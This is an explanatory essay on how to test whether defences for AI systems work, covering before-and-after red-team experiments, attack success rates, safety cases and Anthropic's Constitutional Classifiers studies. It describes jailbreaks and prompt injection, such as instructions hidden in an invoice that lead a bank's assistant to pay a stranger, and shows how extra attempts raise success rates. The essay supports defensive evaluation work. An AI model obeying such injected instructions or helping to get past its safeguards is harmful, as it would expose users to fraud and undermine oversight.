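# Evidence standards for claims that an AI defence works: adversarial testing before and after an intervention

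## What is being claimed when an AI defence is said to work?

People attack AI systems to steal money or data, or to get help that the system's makers have ruled out. A defence is any measure meant to stop them, such as a filter that screens incoming text, retraining, or a limit on what the system may do. Some organisations use the word "safeguard" instead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* uses it to mean a technical measure by which developers of the most advanced AI try to prevent users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. To show that a defence works, developers often attack the system with and without it and compare the results. The change being tested is called the intervention, and the comparison is called a before-and-after test.

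Suppose a bank runs an AI assistant that reads customers' messages and can make payments. Testers attack the assistant 200 times and succeed 24 times. The bank adds a new defence, and the testers make another 200 attacks and succeed 10 times. The bank would probably announce in a press release that the defence works, and might add that it cuts successful attacks by 58%.

Some of the testers' attacks would be jailbreaks, inputs by which a user gets a model to do what its rules forbid. For example, a customer might talk the bank's assistant into revealing someone else's balance. A universal jailbreak, which works for most harmful requests in a domain, is the most valuable kind to an attacker. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone hides instructions in material the assistant reads, such as an invoice, and the assistant follows them against the user's intent. Because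 the bank's assistant can make payments, a successful injection could send a customer's money to a stranger.

Which attacks testers should try depends on the threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and resources they have. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is unusually specific, defining the attacker as an individual with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 available. The bank might be concerned about a fraud gang with its own accounts and plenty of time, which could defeat a defence that stops a lone amateur.

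The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attack goals that count as achieved under a stated counting rule. For the bank it is 12% before the change and 5% after. A judge, which may be a person or a program, decides whether each attack succeeded. The answer can be unclear, for example when the assistant prepares a fraudulent payment and the bank's ordinary fraud check then blocks it. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) uses a simpler formula, jailbroken responses divided by inputs, which gives a different number whenever testers make several attempts at the same goal.

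### Four claims from one pair of figures

An assurance claim is a claim about a system's safety or security, offered with evidence for others to rely on. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. "The defence works" falls short of that, since it leaves open what the defence does and against whom. The bank could attach its figures to at least four more definite statements:

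1. Fewer of these 200 attacks worked.
2. The defence caused the fall.
3. Attacks of this kind will in general work less often.
4. The bank's risk is now acceptable.

Each needs everything that the one above it needs, and something more. The sections below follow this ladder upwards.

To show that fewer attacks worked, the bank needs little more than an accurate log and the same rule for judging success in both rounds. Even this comparison can go wrong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on apples-to-oranges comparisons of attack success rates, or on measurements of low validity. If the first round's judge counted every payment the assistant prepared, and the second round's judge counted only payments that left the bank, 24 and 10 are counts of different things.

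To credit the fall to the defence, the bank has to rule out other explanations, because nobody observed how the second round would have gone without the defence. The more skilled testers may have gone back to other work by then. The company that supplies the underlying model may also have changed it between rounds. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models belonging to third parties, who may update them outside the system owner's control. Chance is another possible explanation, because two rounds of 200 attacks on an unchanged assistant would seldom give identical counts. The gap between 24 and 10 is wide enough to take seriously, though the true fall could be a good deal smaller or larger than seven percentage points.

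Even if the defence did cause the fall, the result covers only the attacks that the testers tried. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), an inference from a test to real use requires a large enough sample, test inputs that represent those the system will meet, and robustness beyond the particular inputs tested. Representative inputs matter because a system can pass every test and still fail disastrously in deployment, if all the harm comes from a type of input that the test almost never includes and real users send almost all the time. If the bank's testers typed every attack into the message box, while real fraudsters plant theirs in scanned invoices, the fall from 12% to 5% puts no limit on how often the fraudsters will succeed. To apply the result to them, the bank has to assume some connection between the two kinds of attack and defend that assumption.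 Fraudsters can also study the new defence and change their approach, and a test with a fixed list of attacks does not capture this.

Even if real fraudsters succeeded exactly 5% of the time, whether that rate was tolerable would depend on how many people try, what each success costs and what the bank's other checks would catch. The attack test measured none of these. If attackers can try as often as they like, with an independent 5% chance each time, they have a 95% chance of at least one success within 59 attempts. Before the defence, they would have had the same chance within 24 attempts. The bank could therefore truthfully say either that the defence more than halved the attack success rate or that attackers now need 35 more attempts for the same chance of success. Lee and colleagues observe that evaluators often compare AI systems with human or automated systems that nobody ever formally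 certified. Showing that a new assistant is better than the old one provides little reassurance if the old one was intolerable.

Clymer and colleagues show how much has to stand between test results and a statement about risk. Their example concerns an AI assistant that malicious users might exploit, and its top claim is that the assistant, given its safeguards, does not pose a risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold. The evidence starts with a red team, people whom the developer pays or otherwise rewards for showing that they can evade the safeguards. To get from there to the top claim, the developer has to argue, among other things, that:

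- the test requests represent what real attackers would ask for;
- the red team is on average more competent than those attackers;
- the model behaves in the test as it does in deployment;
- the developer would notice rising risk and correct it within a set period, for which the example uses one month.

An attack success rate gives none of these. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduces the example, describes the difficulty as deciding what evaluators should measure about a safeguard and what value is good enough for a given level of risk.

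### Why a failed attack proves less than a successful one

Engineers have long tested systems for failures that arise by chance. A bank can feed garbled data into its payment system to measure how often it causes failures. If the sample resembles the garbling that occurs in service, the failure rate in the test is a fair guide to the failure rate later. Unlike random faults, attackers search for a system's weak spot and can exploit it every time once they have found it.

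Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* gave this difference its best-known name. It describes designing for random faults as programming Murphy's computer, after the law that whatever can go wrong will, and designing for a hostile opponent as programming Satan's. Schneier draws the same contrast in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, writing that secure software has to work against an intelligent adversary who tries to make it fail at the worst moment, again and again.

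Anderson and Needham describe a banking case. One of Britain's largest banks wanted its cash machines to keep working while the mainframe was busy overnight, so it stored each customer's PIN on the card in encrypted form. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number, a flaw that random damage to cards would hardly ever have exposed. A criminal with card-encoding equipment found it and taught others, and the fraud led to at least two criminal trials before the bank abandoned the arrangement. Nobody had needed to break the encryption, so it would have done very well if tested alone.

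Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that although a successful attack shows a system is insecure, no observation can establish that it is secure, because the successful attack may not have happened yet. Herley reports using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but few security officers would take that as a reason to recommend six-character passwords.

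The same asymmetry affects how AI researchers judge one another's work. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) describes attack claims as existential and defence claims as implicitly universal: an attack needs to break only one version of one model under favourable conditions, while readers expect a defence to hold across many models, datasets and attackers who adapt. In the bank's case, the ten attempts that succeeded after the change refute any claim that the defence stops everything. The 190 failures show only that these testers, with these methods and this much time, did not get through on those occasions.

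Failed attacks can be evidence that a defence works. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts and compares two hypotheses, that a model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. If no prompt produces harm, the result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is substantial evidence for it. Even a single harmful output would favour the lower rate by a factor of about 7, because a 1% rate should have produced around five. But a model that fails on one prompt in 10,000 would pass the same test without a failure about 95% of the time, so a clean result is hardly any evidence that the true rate is lower than that.

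These calculations assume roughly independent trials at a fixed success rate, which fits a list of prompts better than a fraudster who learns. Under that assumption, the asymmetry between successful and failed attacks applies only to whether anyone can make the system fail at all. One reproducible success nearly settles that question, while no feasible number of failed attempts does. Successes and failures are both evidence of how often a stated kind of attack succeeds.

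Herley proposes that people state the conditions under which they expect a measure to improve outcomes. Without such conditions, no evidence can disprove a claim that the measure improves security. If fraud does not fall, a supporter can answer that the measure is a backup that matters only when the main defence fails, that attackers had an easier route for the time being, or that the attack is too rare for a difference to show. The bank could instead claim that testers with ordinary customer accounts and a day to prepare will get fewer unauthorised payments out of the assistant with the defence than without it. This claim is much narrower than "the defence works", but another round of testing could prove it wrong.

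### Where safety cases come from

A claim of acceptable risk draws on many kinds of evidence, which other industries combine in a document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting where it will be used. The system is presumed unsafe, and its developer has to argue otherwise. A list of tests passed or good practices followed does not qualify unless the developer also explains why they are sufficient.

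The idea of a safety case grew out of accidents. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces it through six British industries, beginning with nuclear power. The Windscale reactor fire of 1957 led to a licensing law in 1959, revised in 1965, that required operators to produce a safety case. Offshore oil followed after the explosion of the Piper Alpha platform on 6 July 1988, which killed 167 people. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) recounts that the public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. On the railways, the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988 changed how the industry assessed risk, and regulations requiring safety cases came in 1994, when privatisation was splitting the network among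 many companies. In civil aviation, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, treats the safety case as a way to get regulatory approval for a service.

Safety in several industries used to mean obeying design rules. Buhl and colleagues explain that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited this approach, because it did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. They see a similar case for AI, because the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules and developers know their own systems best. A regulator can therefore let developers choose their methods and require them to justify the result in a form that outsiders can scrutinise. Interest in safety cases has grown since 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that they appear in the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the AI Security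 Institute's research agenda and the International AI Safety Report.

Sujan and colleagues found that other industries had adopted safety cases because the idea was plausible, without empirical evidence that they work better than other forms of regulation. Certifying an aircraft does not require a safety case, yet aircraft have an extremely low accident rate. An official review of the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, severely criticised the way its safety case had become a paper exercise.

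Feakins and colleagues object more specifically that the AI versions tend to argue, at the point of release, that a system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They say an aircraft is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are one part of the argument. By that standard, the argument for the bank's assistant would have to cover the 24 and the 10 and also the earlier decision to let an assistant that reads strangers' text make payments at all.

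## How should a before-and-after test be run so that the change can be credited to the defence?

To credit the defence with the fall from 24 successes to 10, the bank needs to estimate how the second round would have gone without it. It can do this with a controlled experiment in which testers attack the old and new versions side by side, with everything except the defence kept the same.

### Setting up the comparison

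Before testing, the bank should write down its claim and its pass mark, which might be no more than half as many unauthorised payments with the defence as without it. Otherwise, a team could choose its headline result afterwards from the many outcomes the bank will record, such as payments prepared, payments sent and balances revealed. Suppose the bank tracks five unrelated outcomes and the defence does nothing. Each has about an even chance of falling, so at least one will fall about 97% of the time, and the team could report that fall as evidence that the defence works.

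The conditions that must stay fixed depend on the claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends holding the tasks, scoring and budget constant for a controlled comparison. For a claim that a safeguard can withstand attack, it recommends using the strongest credible attack that the relevant adversary could mount, which may be quite different for each version. The bank wants to know what its defence changed, so it needs the controlled comparison.

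The test should therefore use the same model version, settings, assistant instructions, tools and attack budget before and after the change. The budget alone can change results substantially. OpenAI cites a test by the AI Security Institute in which an AI agent attacked a simulated computer network. Raising the agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, improved its performance by up to 59%. If the bank's testers had two days with the old assistant and one with the new, some of the fall in successful attacks would come from the shorter time.

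A bank that rents its model may be unable to stop the provider from updating it. The bank can still test the system with and without the defence in the same period, alternating between the two, so that an unannounced update affects both. Evaluators face a similar problem when they change their own tests. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and evaluated models again with the new tasks and software.

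Testers differ in skill, so the bank should assign them to versions at random. If twenty testers make twenty attempts each, ten of them produce the 200 attacks on the old version and the other ten produce the 200 on the new one. One outstanding tester could still skew the result. The bank can reduce that risk by ranking the testers on past performance, pairing neighbours in the ranking, and tossing a coin to decide which member of each pair attacks which version. Nobody should attack both versions, because lessons from one would carry over to the other. If the attacks come from a fixed list, the testers simply run each one on both versions, preferably several times, since a language model can respond differently to the same input.

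The testers should not know which version they are attacking. If they believe the assistant is defended, they may give up early or try harder to break it. A new filter with its own refusal message could reveal the version, so the bank may need to give both versions the same wording. The judge should also see the transcripts in mixed order and without the version's name, because a judge who hopes the defence works may decide doubtful cases in its favour.

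The bank's engineers will have studied some attacks while building the defence. Repeating those attacks shows whether the engineers fixed what they set out to fix. To learn whether the defence also works against other attacks, the bank needs to test it with attacks the engineers never saw. Organisations that test commercial models keep their test items private for the same reason. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on leading models, does this to keep the items out of training data.

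The system being tested can also contaminate the attacks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report testing eight models for MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They had used one of the eight, a small Qwen model, to generate prompts for one attack and to help choose the most effective attack settings. They noticed the overlap only after running the test, and they warn that it may have made Qwen look more vulnerable than it is. In the bank's test, attacks refined against the old assistant would likewise make the new one's improvement look larger than it is.

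If the defence has several parts, the testers should also run versions with one part missing. Suppose the bank added an input filter and a rule that customers must confirm any payment to a new payee. The rule might stop every fraudulent payment by itself, in which case the filter annoys customers without preventing any more fraud. When two parts stop the same attacks, removing either one makes little difference, so the bank should also test each part alone before deciding that both are useless.

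### How an unchanged system can appear to improve

A side-by-side test protects against several false improvements. A silent model update affects both versions, and so does testers' fatigue after two weeks of testing. Learning has the opposite effect from fatigue, because testers who have become better at attacking by the second round can hide a real improvement. Using one judge for both versions rules out a change in how successes are counted.

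Training on the test attacks is harder to catch. It affects only the new version, so running the old version alongside it doesn't reveal the problem. The defended assistant does resist those attacks, but it may not resist others equally well. Testers can detect this only by using attacks they have kept from the engineers.

Choosing attacks because they worked creates another false improvement. Suppose a team runs 1,000 attacks once each, and each has a 20% chance of success. About 200 succeed, and the team keeps those as its test set. It then runs them again on the same system with no defence added. Each attack still has a 20% chance of success, so about 40 succeed, and the success rate appears to have fallen from 100% to 20%.

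Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A group chosen for an extreme result will usually be less extreme next time, because luck helped to put its members in the group. The size of the effect depends on how much the attacks differ from one another. If their success probabilities vary, and each run is independent, the expected success rate of the selected attacks on a rerun is:

mean + (variance ÷ mean)

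If every attack has the same 20% chance of success, the variance is zero and 20% succeed in the rerun. If half the attacks have a 10% chance and half have a 30% chance, the variance is 0.01 and 25% succeed in the rerun, or about 50 of the 200. The apparent fall disappears only if 200 of the attacks always work and the other 800 never do.

The remedy is to rerun the selected attacks against the unchanged system as a control. If 40 succeed against the unchanged system and 10 against the defended one, the defence can be credited with the fall from 40 to 10, a reduction of 75%. Without the control, the team would have claimed 95%. The bank would make the same mistake if it retested only its 24 successful attacks on the new assistant. If every attack had a 12% chance of success, only about three would work again on the old assistant, so the bank could report stopping 21 of the 24 even if it had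 changed nothing.

The same effect may help explain why published attacks sometimes do worse when retested. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates in the papers that introduced the attacks they used. They cite different definitions of success, different settings and newer models. Researchers also have more reason to publish an attack that did well in its first test.

### Publishing both halves

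The bank's "before" test used an assistant without the new defence, though the underlying model probably had some safety training. Comparing against this baseline shows what the new defence added. A baseline with no defences at all shows what an attacker could do if every defence failed, and it is central to a proposal about what AI companies should publish.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call a defence a "mitigation" in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. Their pre-mitigation model refuses no requests, and the field calls such a model helpful-only. Developers may have to make this version specially, because they often train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time. The post-mitigation model has its safety training and filters in place, and is usually the one that customers use.

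Tests of the pre-mitigation model estimate the harm an attacker could do with unrestricted access, whether through a jailbreak, further training that strips out the refusals, or theft of the model. That harm may be small even if the model answers every dangerous question, because its answers may be useless. These tests don't measure how hard it would be to get such access. Post-mitigation tests show how well the defences hold against the attacks that testers tried, but not how much harm a better attack could do. A model that refuses every dangerous question may still be unsafe to release for download, because users can retrain it.

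Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models. They measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, and willingness to help with 39 open-ended requests that a safety filter had classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but o1 complied with no more than 15% of the requests and GPT-4o with about 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% on knowledge and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%, and both complied about as rarely as o1. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a summary by the same team, applies limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. Under those limits, o1 might be safe to offer as a monitored service, GPT-4o would need stronger defences first, and the other two might be safe even with broader access.

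The summary calls the limits arbitrary, and the conclusions depend heavily on them. If 80% knowledge were acceptable, all four models might be fit to deploy, and GPT-4o's compliance would be mainly a warning about its successors. The team also had no access to pre-mitigation models, so they gave the multiple-choice questions to the ordinary versions, which rarely refused them, and treated the scores as a lower bound. The case study therefore combines a measure of knowledge with a measure of refusal. It does not show how much any developer's defences reduced successful attacks, because that would require running the same attacks on the pre-mitigation and ordinary versions of each model.

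Bowen and colleagues surveyed developers' reports and found detailed results from both before and after mitigation only in OpenAI's report on o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models but did not say how often they refused. Google reported only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5, Meta gave one vague sentence about chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and DeepSeek's report on V3 contained no safety evaluation.

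Developers have since published more about their defences. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), released in redacted form, argues that the company's safeguards meet its own standard for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving US and UK government testers helpful-only models and the scores that its filters assigned to their attacks. OpenAI's 2026 playbook asks evaluators to report the claim, the exact system tested, the budget and the checks they made for distorted results, but its list does not include a run without the safeguards. Gray Swan's reports from November 2026 give the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons breaks a model's safeguards, which was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.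 These figures were measured with the safeguards in place, so they don't show how useful the answers would be to an attacker who got through.

One objection to the proposal is that a safety case needs only one sound argument, either that the model cannot do anything dangerous or that it refuses so reliably that its hidden abilities may not matter. Bowen and colleagues reply that companies also need the results to plan, because a harmless model's refusals indicate whether the same defences might hold in a more capable successor. Another objection is that making an unguarded model is itself risky. Bowen and colleagues thought that tight security could deal with this, but the concern has proved more than theoretical. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that, after incidents in outside organisations' test environments, it asked everyone testing its unreleased models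 with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of safety practices.

### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons measures a different kind of before-and-after change, in which the system stays the same and only the prompts change. Its Resilience Gap is the share of safe responses to plain harmful requests minus the share when testers wrap the same requests in jailbreaks. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that the safety score of 39 text models fell by an average of 19.81 percentage points in the first version of the benchmark. In the version that Maple and colleagues ran in 2026, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points.

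Maple and colleagues warn against concluding that models had become much harder to jailbreak, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge had all changed between versions. The comparison within each version is much better controlled, since both sets of prompts have the same harmful aims and go through the same judge.

The Resilience Gap measures how much a system's behaviour worsens under attack, so it is a poor guide to whether a defence helped. Suppose an assistant gives unsafe responses to 10% of plain requests and 20% of jailbreaks, and a new defence cuts these rates to 2% and 18%. The assistant has become safer in both conditions, yet its gap has grown from 10 percentage points to 16. Testers need all four rates to measure the defence's effect.

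Three of the eight models in the 2026 test had negative gaps, meaning they behaved better under attack. Maple and colleagues say this could reflect real robustness, a failure to understand the disguised requests, errors by the judge, or a habit of refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak. A model with that habit might also refuse harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks.

### A worked study: Constitutional Classifiers

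*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a defence that Anthropic built against universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The defence uses two classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. One screens the user's input, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can cut it short. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

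The study covers two versions of this defence, and its best-known results are split between them. Human testers attacked an early prototype through a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people and counted 183 of them as active. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One seemed to, but only because a software fault let more text through after the classifier had flagged the output.

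This is good evidence that the prototype was hard to break, but the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The exercise also had no control group attacking the model without classifiers for the same reward, so we cannot tell how much the classifiers lengthened the search. The nearest substitute is Sharma and colleagues' observation that the successful reports did not include well-known universal jailbreaks, which work on models without classifiers.

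The before-and-after figures come from automated tests of a later version that uses less compute, which Anthropic trained to block information on chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, says the company generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. With the classifiers, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and compute use rose by 23.7%. This part of the study had a proper control, because the model and the attacks were the same in both conditions.

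Sharma and colleagues also held back 5,681 attempts that used techniques they had not used to vary the training data. However, they set the classifiers' alarm thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms. If that dataset included the held-back attempts, the 4.4% makes the classifiers look somewhat better than they are. They had also discarded prompts that failed against a helpful-only model. This helps explain why the starting figure was as high as 86%, but it cannot explain the gap between the two versions of Claude, because both faced the same filtered prompts.

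Another experiment in the same study shows how much the success rate before a defence is added depends on the attacks. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts from the human exercise and ran them against successive layers of defence. The success rate was about 16% for a helpful-only model, 14% after ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. They think the rates were low throughout because the testers had often reworded the questions until little of the harmful meaning was left. The input classifier made the largest difference, but it was added before the output classifier. No results were reported for the output classifier without the input classifier, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two is more useful.

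In February 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It left the classifiers unchanged all week, so every participant faced the same defence. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four got through all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. All four succeeded on the sixth or seventh day, so a five-day test would have recorded no successes.

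The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out. Anthropic also says that in normal service it could have monitored for repeated alarms and updated the classifiers during the week.

### The cost to legitimate users

The 44% refusal rate shows why testers must try a defence on legitimate requests as well as attacks. The bank could reduce its attack success rate to zero by switching the assistant off. A defence that refuses nearly everything is almost as easy to build, and testers who measured only attacks would rank it above any defence that refuses more selectively.

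Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tries to prevent a model from scoring well by refusing everything. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight because the harms it covers are so serious. The harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones, which makes the test harder than one based on everyday chat, where even a crude filter would seldom block a request.

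A developer needs both kinds of sample because they can give very different results. The increase of 0.38 percentage points in the Anthropic study came from 5,000 ordinary conversations, so it amounts to 19 extra refusals. Anthropic describes the increase as not statistically significant, which means that the sample was too small to distinguish it from chance, though the true increase may not be zero. The effect was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's original constitution, which covered more kinds of weapon, the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%. A company that quoted the 0.38 points for the broader defence would understate how often it blocks harmless requests.

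The bank should run both versions of the assistant on the same sample of honest requests that resemble fraud, such as payments to new suppliers, forwarded invoices full of instructions and urgent transfers, and count how many payments each version completes correctly. Counting only refusals would miss a defence that makes the assistant accept a task and then abandon it halfway. If the assistant handled 100,000 requests a day, an increase of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate would mean 380 more refusals a day, most of them affecting honest customers unless attacks were very common.

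### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to make the defence stronger while using less compute. They had found that attackers could exploit the separation between the input and output classifiers, because some disguised answers look harmless to a classifier that has not seen the question. They replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the whole exchange. To reduce compute, they put a lightweight screen in front of it, so that the classifier examined only suspicious exchanges. In the final system, the screen is a probe, a very small program that reads the model's internal signals.

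Human testers attacked each design. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Model it protected | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier type, separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
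| Whole-exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system used about one-fortieth of the computing power of the whole-exchange classifier. Over an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, no tester found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. The team measured the system's refusals by shadow deployment, running the classifiers on real traffic without letting them block anything. This is a sensible way to find out how much a defence would hinder legitimate users before turning it on.

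When Cunningham and colleagues tested the earlier type of system themselves, it refused 0.073% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.050% for the final system. This is a closer comparison than the one they make with the 0.38% refusal rate in the 2025 study. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

The security comparison is even less controlled. The protected model changed twice, and the target questions and the bounty also changed. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of protected model matters little, because the 2025 study found that robustness came mainly from the classifiers. They offer no similar argument for the questions or the bounty, and a change in either could have made vulnerabilities rarer. The counts are also small. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found about four at the earlier system's rate.

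The results also depended on who attacked. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. To credit the falling rate to the classifiers alone, Anthropic would have had to test all four systems on the same model during the same weeks, with the same questions and rewards and with testers assigned at random.

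## When do two attack success rates measure the same thing?

Even a carefully controlled experiment can produce two attack success rates that measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the problem using the estimand, the statistical term for the true quantity that a measured rate estimates. The bank wants to know how often attacks of this kind succeed in general, which is the estimand. The 24 successes it saw in 200 attacks give an estimate of 12%.

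They argue that if a medical trial compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, nobody would accept a higher figure for the new drug as proof that it was better, no matter how many patients took part. This kind of mismatch is easy to miss in AI red teaming because researchers call all the figures "attack success rates".

### What an attack success rate estimates

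In their account, three things fix the estimand:

- the goal distribution, meaning what attackers want and how often they want each thing;
- the success criterion, meaning what the system has to do for an attack to count as successful;
- the attack conditions, such as the attacker's access, knowledge and resources.

In a test, a list of prompts represents the goals, a judge applies the criterion, and testers or attack programs work within a budget. Chouldechova and colleagues say that two rates support a comparison if the estimands are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate measures its own estimand accurately, which they call measurement validity. A precise definition is not enough. If testers defined unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", a judge could apply that rule perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

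The two procedures can differ and still measure the same thing. A test for toxic language in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but the same definition of toxicity can apply to both.

A change in the mix of attack goals could produce the bank's whole result. Suppose attacks aimed at revealing a customer's balance succeed 20% of the time and attacks aimed at making a payment succeed 4% of the time. An even mix gives an overall rate of 12%. If only one attack in sixteen is aimed at a balance, the rate is 5%, even though the bank has added no defence. Chouldechova and colleagues see a related problem in studies that rank a model's weaknesses by type of harm. Researchers rarely match the difficulty of the prompts across types, so a model may be tested with easy prompts on adult content and hard ones on hate speech. The ranking would make sense if the prompts came from real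 use, in the proportions that users send them.

The attack conditions can change too. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Under the two types of automated attack that all three faced, the success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1. But Franco added Fable 5.1 some months later, after replacing the model that wrote the attacks. The rates for the two Fable models therefore come from different attackers as well as different targets.

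Franco still thinks Fable 5.1 is weaker, partly because attack success rates rose so unevenly. Attacks that rephrase a request persuasively succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1, while attacks that search through many prompts rose only from 5.02% to 8.75%. A stronger attacker should have raised both rates more evenly. This is some evidence for Franco's view, but the newer attacker could be better at persuasion than at search. Running it against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done that.

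### One try against the best of many

Most studies report the share of goals that attackers achieved, whether a goal took one try or hundreds. Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared two ways of attacking Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. The older method refined a prompt over 500 steps, and Huang and colleagues then took a single response to the final prompt. For their own method, they sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings that control how the model picks its words, or 392 responses per request. A scoring program chose the most promising response, and the judge assessed it. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.31 for the older method and 0.89 for theirs, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

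The second figure is close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeds. If each response has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)³⁹²

A request with a 1% chance of succeeding per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The older method got one try, so the two rates do not show which method is better. A fairer test would have given the older method 392 tries as well, by sampling a response at 392 of its 500 steps.

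Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well an attacker could do without a jailbreak method. They took 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 such methods, and sent each one unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the best method on this model, and below 60% for many of the others. They had given each method about 50 tries, but their baseline of 31% came from a single try at the plain request. The two teams used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable either. Still, much of the sophisticated methods' apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

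A one-try rate alone isn't enough to calculate a many-try rate, which also depends on how the successes are spread across goals. If 5% of tries succeed on average because 5% of goals succeed every time and the rest never do, the rate stays at 5% however many tries the attacker makes. If every goal instead has the same 5% chance on each try, the rate over 50 tries is 92%. Other spreads give results in between. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they made the output of Llama 2 13B Chat more random. The one-try rate stayed near 20% under most settings, while the rate for the best of 49 tries rose because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

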